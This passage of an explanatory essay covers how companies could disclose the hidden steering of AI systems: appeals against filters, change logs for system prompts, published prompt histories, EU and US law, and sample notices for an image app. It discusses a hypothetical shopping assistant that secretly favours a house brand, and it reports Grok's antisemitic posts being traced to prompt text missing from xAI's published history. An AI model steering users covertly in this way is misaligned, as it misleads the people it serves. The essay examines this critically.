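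Safeguards that protect other people can't have an opt-out, because the people they are meant to stop would use it. Users should be able to contest a decision instead. Vought's memo requires vendors to give federal users a way to report biased outputs, but "a general inbox" is enough to comply. An inbox is better than nothing, though someone who writes to it may never learn whether anybody read the message. A proper appeal identifies the flagged request, goes to a person who can reverse the decision and gives the user an answer.

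If reviewers overturn 40% of contested flags, the filter is too broad. If they overturn none, the filter may be excellent, or the reviewers may be upholding flags automatically. The company can check by adding some obviously harmless requests to the queue and counting how many the reviewers release. Low use of an opt-out is also hard to interpret unless the company asks people whether they could find it.

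### Test understanding and log every change

A company can easily count how many people saw a notice, but that doesn't show whether they understood it. Many participants in the experiments on defaults saw a notice without taking it in. After people have used the product, they should be asked what the company changed, why, and what they could do about it. At least one question should include a comforting wrong answer, such as "The assistant chose this kettle only because it suited me best."

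A company that interviews a dozen users will find the confusing words in a notice within a day. To learn whether the notice changes what people buy or believe, it needs a randomised trial, usually a much larger one than it expects. It should also test people who have already seen the notice fifty times, because they may no longer notice it even if it works on new users. The company should decide before testing what share of users has to understand the notice, so that it isn't tempted to accept whatever share it gets. If repeated rewriting doesn't help, the steering may be too complicated to disclose in one line, which is a reason to simplify it.

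Every change to the steering needs a log entry with the time, the old and new text, the reason and the person who approved it. The company can publish this log manually or automatically. Manual publishing lets someone remove a dangerous detail first, but lines can also be left out. When xAI explained Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025, it blamed prompt text that Willison found was missing from its published prompt history. He recommended that the public copy update automatically whenever xAI deployed a new prompt.

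For text that must stay secret for a while, the company can publish a fingerprint, a short code that a program computes from the text. Changing a single letter produces a different code, so when the company later releases the text, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the text hasn't changed since the fingerprint was published. The company should add some random characters to the text before computing the code, so that people can't identify a short instruction by testing guesses. Reviewers still need to look at the logs, because a fingerprint can't prove that the model received that text.

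### What companies publish now

Anthropic began publishing the system prompts of its Claude apps in August 2024. Willison (2024), in *Anthropic Release Notes*, noted that the first entries covered three models and that the company promised to record future changes. Some models now have several dated entries, and by April 2026 Willison had turned the collection into a timeline for comparing versions (*Claude system prompts as a git timeline*). The log tracks changes well, but the published text is incomplete. Anthropic leaves other versions unpublished, and its prompt updates don't apply to the API, where developers write their own prompts.

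xAI has published Grok's prompts on GitHub since May 2025. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a listing of the collection, describes the files as templates, meaning that software can fill in parts of them when they are used. A reader of a template may not see everything the model receives, even if the company updates the public copy at once.

Other companies had disclosed less when the Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025) compared them in July 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published no system prompts for their leading models. Meta and DeepSeek had released their models' weights, so anyone running a copy could choose the prompt, but neither had disclosed the prompt of its own chat service.

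Several companies also publish general statements of how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the company's instructions above a developer's, and a developer's above a user's. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution lets a deployer restrict what Claude discusses, but directs Claude to tell users what it can't help with so that they can look elsewhere. In September 2026, Microsoft published a code of conduct for its own models, but only as a draft, which doesn't commit the company to its aims. Such documents help with the second step because users can hold a company to the aims it has declared, but they don't show which instructions a model received at a given time.

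Jana Lasser of the University of Graz thinks the instructions companies give their AI systems may reveal more than their public declarations. In *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, Lasser (2026) imagines companies writing their core values into the prompts of the AI agents their staff use. An inspector could then check whether a prompt includes the responsibility promised on the company's website. Lasser also suggests that citizens might vote on parts of the prompts their governments use, but worries that decisions would become too uniform, and that companies can train values into a model, where nobody can read them. Inspectors should therefore test the model's behaviour even when they find no problem in its prompt.

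OpenAI discloses prompt rewriting by returning the revised prompt with each image. This is the most exact disclosure of all, but it goes to developers, who can leave it out of their apps.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act contains two articles that seem made for hidden steering, and neither covers most of it. Article 5 has banned certain manipulative AI practices since 2 February 2025, a date given in the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* sets out the conditions for the ban on manipulation, all of which must hold:

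1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques aim at or result in a material distortion of people's behaviour, so that they make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A plausible causal link must also connect the technique, the decision and the harm. The company need not have intended the harm, which makes the ban stricter than it looks. But the fourth condition, significant harm, excludes most commercial steering. A shopper who pays €5 too much for a house-brand kettle may have been deceived but has not suffered significant harm.

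The harm condition can also exempt techniques that Thaler and Sunstein would reject. According to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the Commission's examples of systems unlikely to cause significant harm include ones that use subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. Disclosure isn't a complete defence, because the ban can also cover techniques that people know about but can't resist. Unlike the publicity test, which is about the reasons for steering people, Article 5 is therefore mainly about harm.

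Two further bans, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists prompt design, guardrails that act on prompts at run time and content filters among the safeguards a provider could use. European law thus gives some providers a strong reason to steer outputs, but the bans concern preventing the material, not telling users how it was prevented.

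Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of chatbots and similar systems must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. One prominent notice at the start is usually enough, though the European Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as financial advice and AI companions. Article 50 also requires providers to mark AI-generated content in a form that machines can detect. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add these marks, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover (Faegre Drinker, 2026).

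The shopping assistant could satisfy the first of these duties with "Hello, I'm an AI" without mentioning the house brand. The Commission comes closest to requiring disclosure of steering in its guidance that AI agents should reveal the person they act for. That would help someone who gets a call from a landlord's agent. It would help much less with a shop's own assistant, because the shopper already knows whose assistant it is but not what the shop has told it to favour.

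Older consumer law may protect her better. Traders in the European Union must not mislead consumers, by statement or omission, about a product's main characteristics. Online platforms must also explain the main factors that rank their recommendations. The Commission notes in its guidelines that both sets of duties still apply alongside Article 50. A regulator could plausibly argue that a secret preference for the house brand is a main characteristic of a shopping assistant, but the guidelines, which aren't binding, don't settle that question.

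### What American law requires

In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act already prohibits deceptive business practices, whether or not they involve AI. According to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*, a company deceives if what it says, omits or does is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and affect what they do about the product. A company whose assistant calls its advice impartial while favouring the house brand would clearly risk violating Section 5. The case is harder to judge if the assistant never claimed to be impartial.

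On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed to treat such cases as deceptive too. Its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) argues that a company may deceive consumers by steering an AI away from what they reasonably expect, but that truthful statements about the model's aims may prevent this. According to Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026), the proposal would not apply to some steering, such as blocking illegal content and preventing cyberattacks, and honest technical errors would not break the law on their own.

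Holland & Knight (2026) still described the FTC's policy statement as a proposal on 19 August. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* explains that even a final version would be guidance on how the agency reads existing law, not a new rule.

EFF (2026), from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that the proposal would violate the constitutional right to free speech by making a government agency the judge of which AI answers are accurate enough, and that requiring disclaimers would make the problem worse. The FTC would also apply its theory to companies that alter outputs to comply with state laws, and it singled out Colorado's law against discrimination by AI. EPIC (2026), from a privacy organisation, replies that obeying a consumer protection law isn't deceptive and that the agency is trying to bypass the legislature.

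These objections are strongest when people disagree about what an accurate answer would be, as they do about much of politics. They are weak against a rule that a shop must disclose that it favours its own kettles, because people can tell that the shop hid its interest without deciding which kettle is best. A narrower policy on undisclosed commercial steering would avoid most of the dispute.

The federal government has separate rules for the AI it buys. An executive order of July 2025 directs agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Unusually, the order (Federal Register, 2025) lets vendors meet the requirement to be transparent about such judgements by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other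 relevant documents.

Vought's memo of December 2025 implements the order in two tiers. Every vendor must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or system, resources for users and the feedback channel. Agencies may ask for more, including system prompts, the types of output that filters restrict, and changes made to satisfy any government other than the federal government. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) explained the requirements for its own contracts. The memo exempts national security systems and expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

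A vendor can therefore comply without showing anyone its system prompt, unless the agency asks for it. If it does, the prompt goes to the agency, and a citizen using a chatbot on a government website may never see it. Hickok (2026) also criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Outside federal purchasing, the order doesn't bind companies.

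### Two notices for ten million requests

Suppose an image app receives 10 million requests a day. It rewrites every prompt to add detail, and it uses a classifier for graphic violence to route 0.03% of requests to a more limited image model. The rewriting affects all 10 million requests, while the switch to the limited model affects 3,000.

Someone who makes five pictures a day would see a fallback notice about once in 667 days if flags fell evenly on everyone. Most people will be reading it for the first time, so it can interrupt them but has to explain itself. Imagine that the app flags the woman who asked for a poster for her father's memorial, because her request mentions a death:

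> **A more limited model made this picture.** Our automatic filter judged that your request might involve graphic violence. We don't let our main model make violent pictures. The filter makes mistakes, and we're sorry if this is one.
>
> *Ask a person to check* | *What we filter, what we keep secret and who reviews it*

The notice states what changed, what triggered the change and its aim, and the second link leads to the published rule, its history and the outside reviewers. It doesn't reveal which words set off the filter. If 5% of the people notified ask for a check, reviewers will have 150 cases a day. At ten minutes each, that is 25 hours of work a day, enough for about four people. Flags won't be spread evenly across users, so a medical illustrator might see this notice every morning. The app should offer such a person a lasting exemption after the third successful appeal.

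A similar pop-up for rewriting would appear 10 million times a day, and people would soon close it unread. Human appeals would be impossible too, since 5% of users would generate 500,000 cases and occupy nearly 12,000 reviewers. The app needs a small standing indicator under every picture, with the revised prompt on view and a control that people can use themselves:

> **We added detail to your prompt.**
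>
> *Prompt used:* A memorial poster with the Seattle skyline in watercolour, **the Space Needle against a setting sun, and snow-covered Mount Rainier behind it.**
>
> We add detail because short prompts leave a lot open. If you have a particular picture in mind, your own words may work better.
>
> *Edit this prompt* | *Use only my words from now on*

The bold type lets her find the mountain at a glance. The advice about a particular picture reflects the Berkeley experiment, in which rewriting hindered people who were trying to match a specific picture. If the app had also deleted a politician's name, the indicator would need another line: "We removed a name because we don't make pictures of public figures." The switch must not appear to restore the name, because it turns off only the added detail and the rule about public figures still applies.

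Few people will open the edit box, but low use alone doesn't mean the indicator has failed, because many users will like the sunset. A better warning sign is a user who types "no mountain" three times, gets a mountain each time and never uses the switch.
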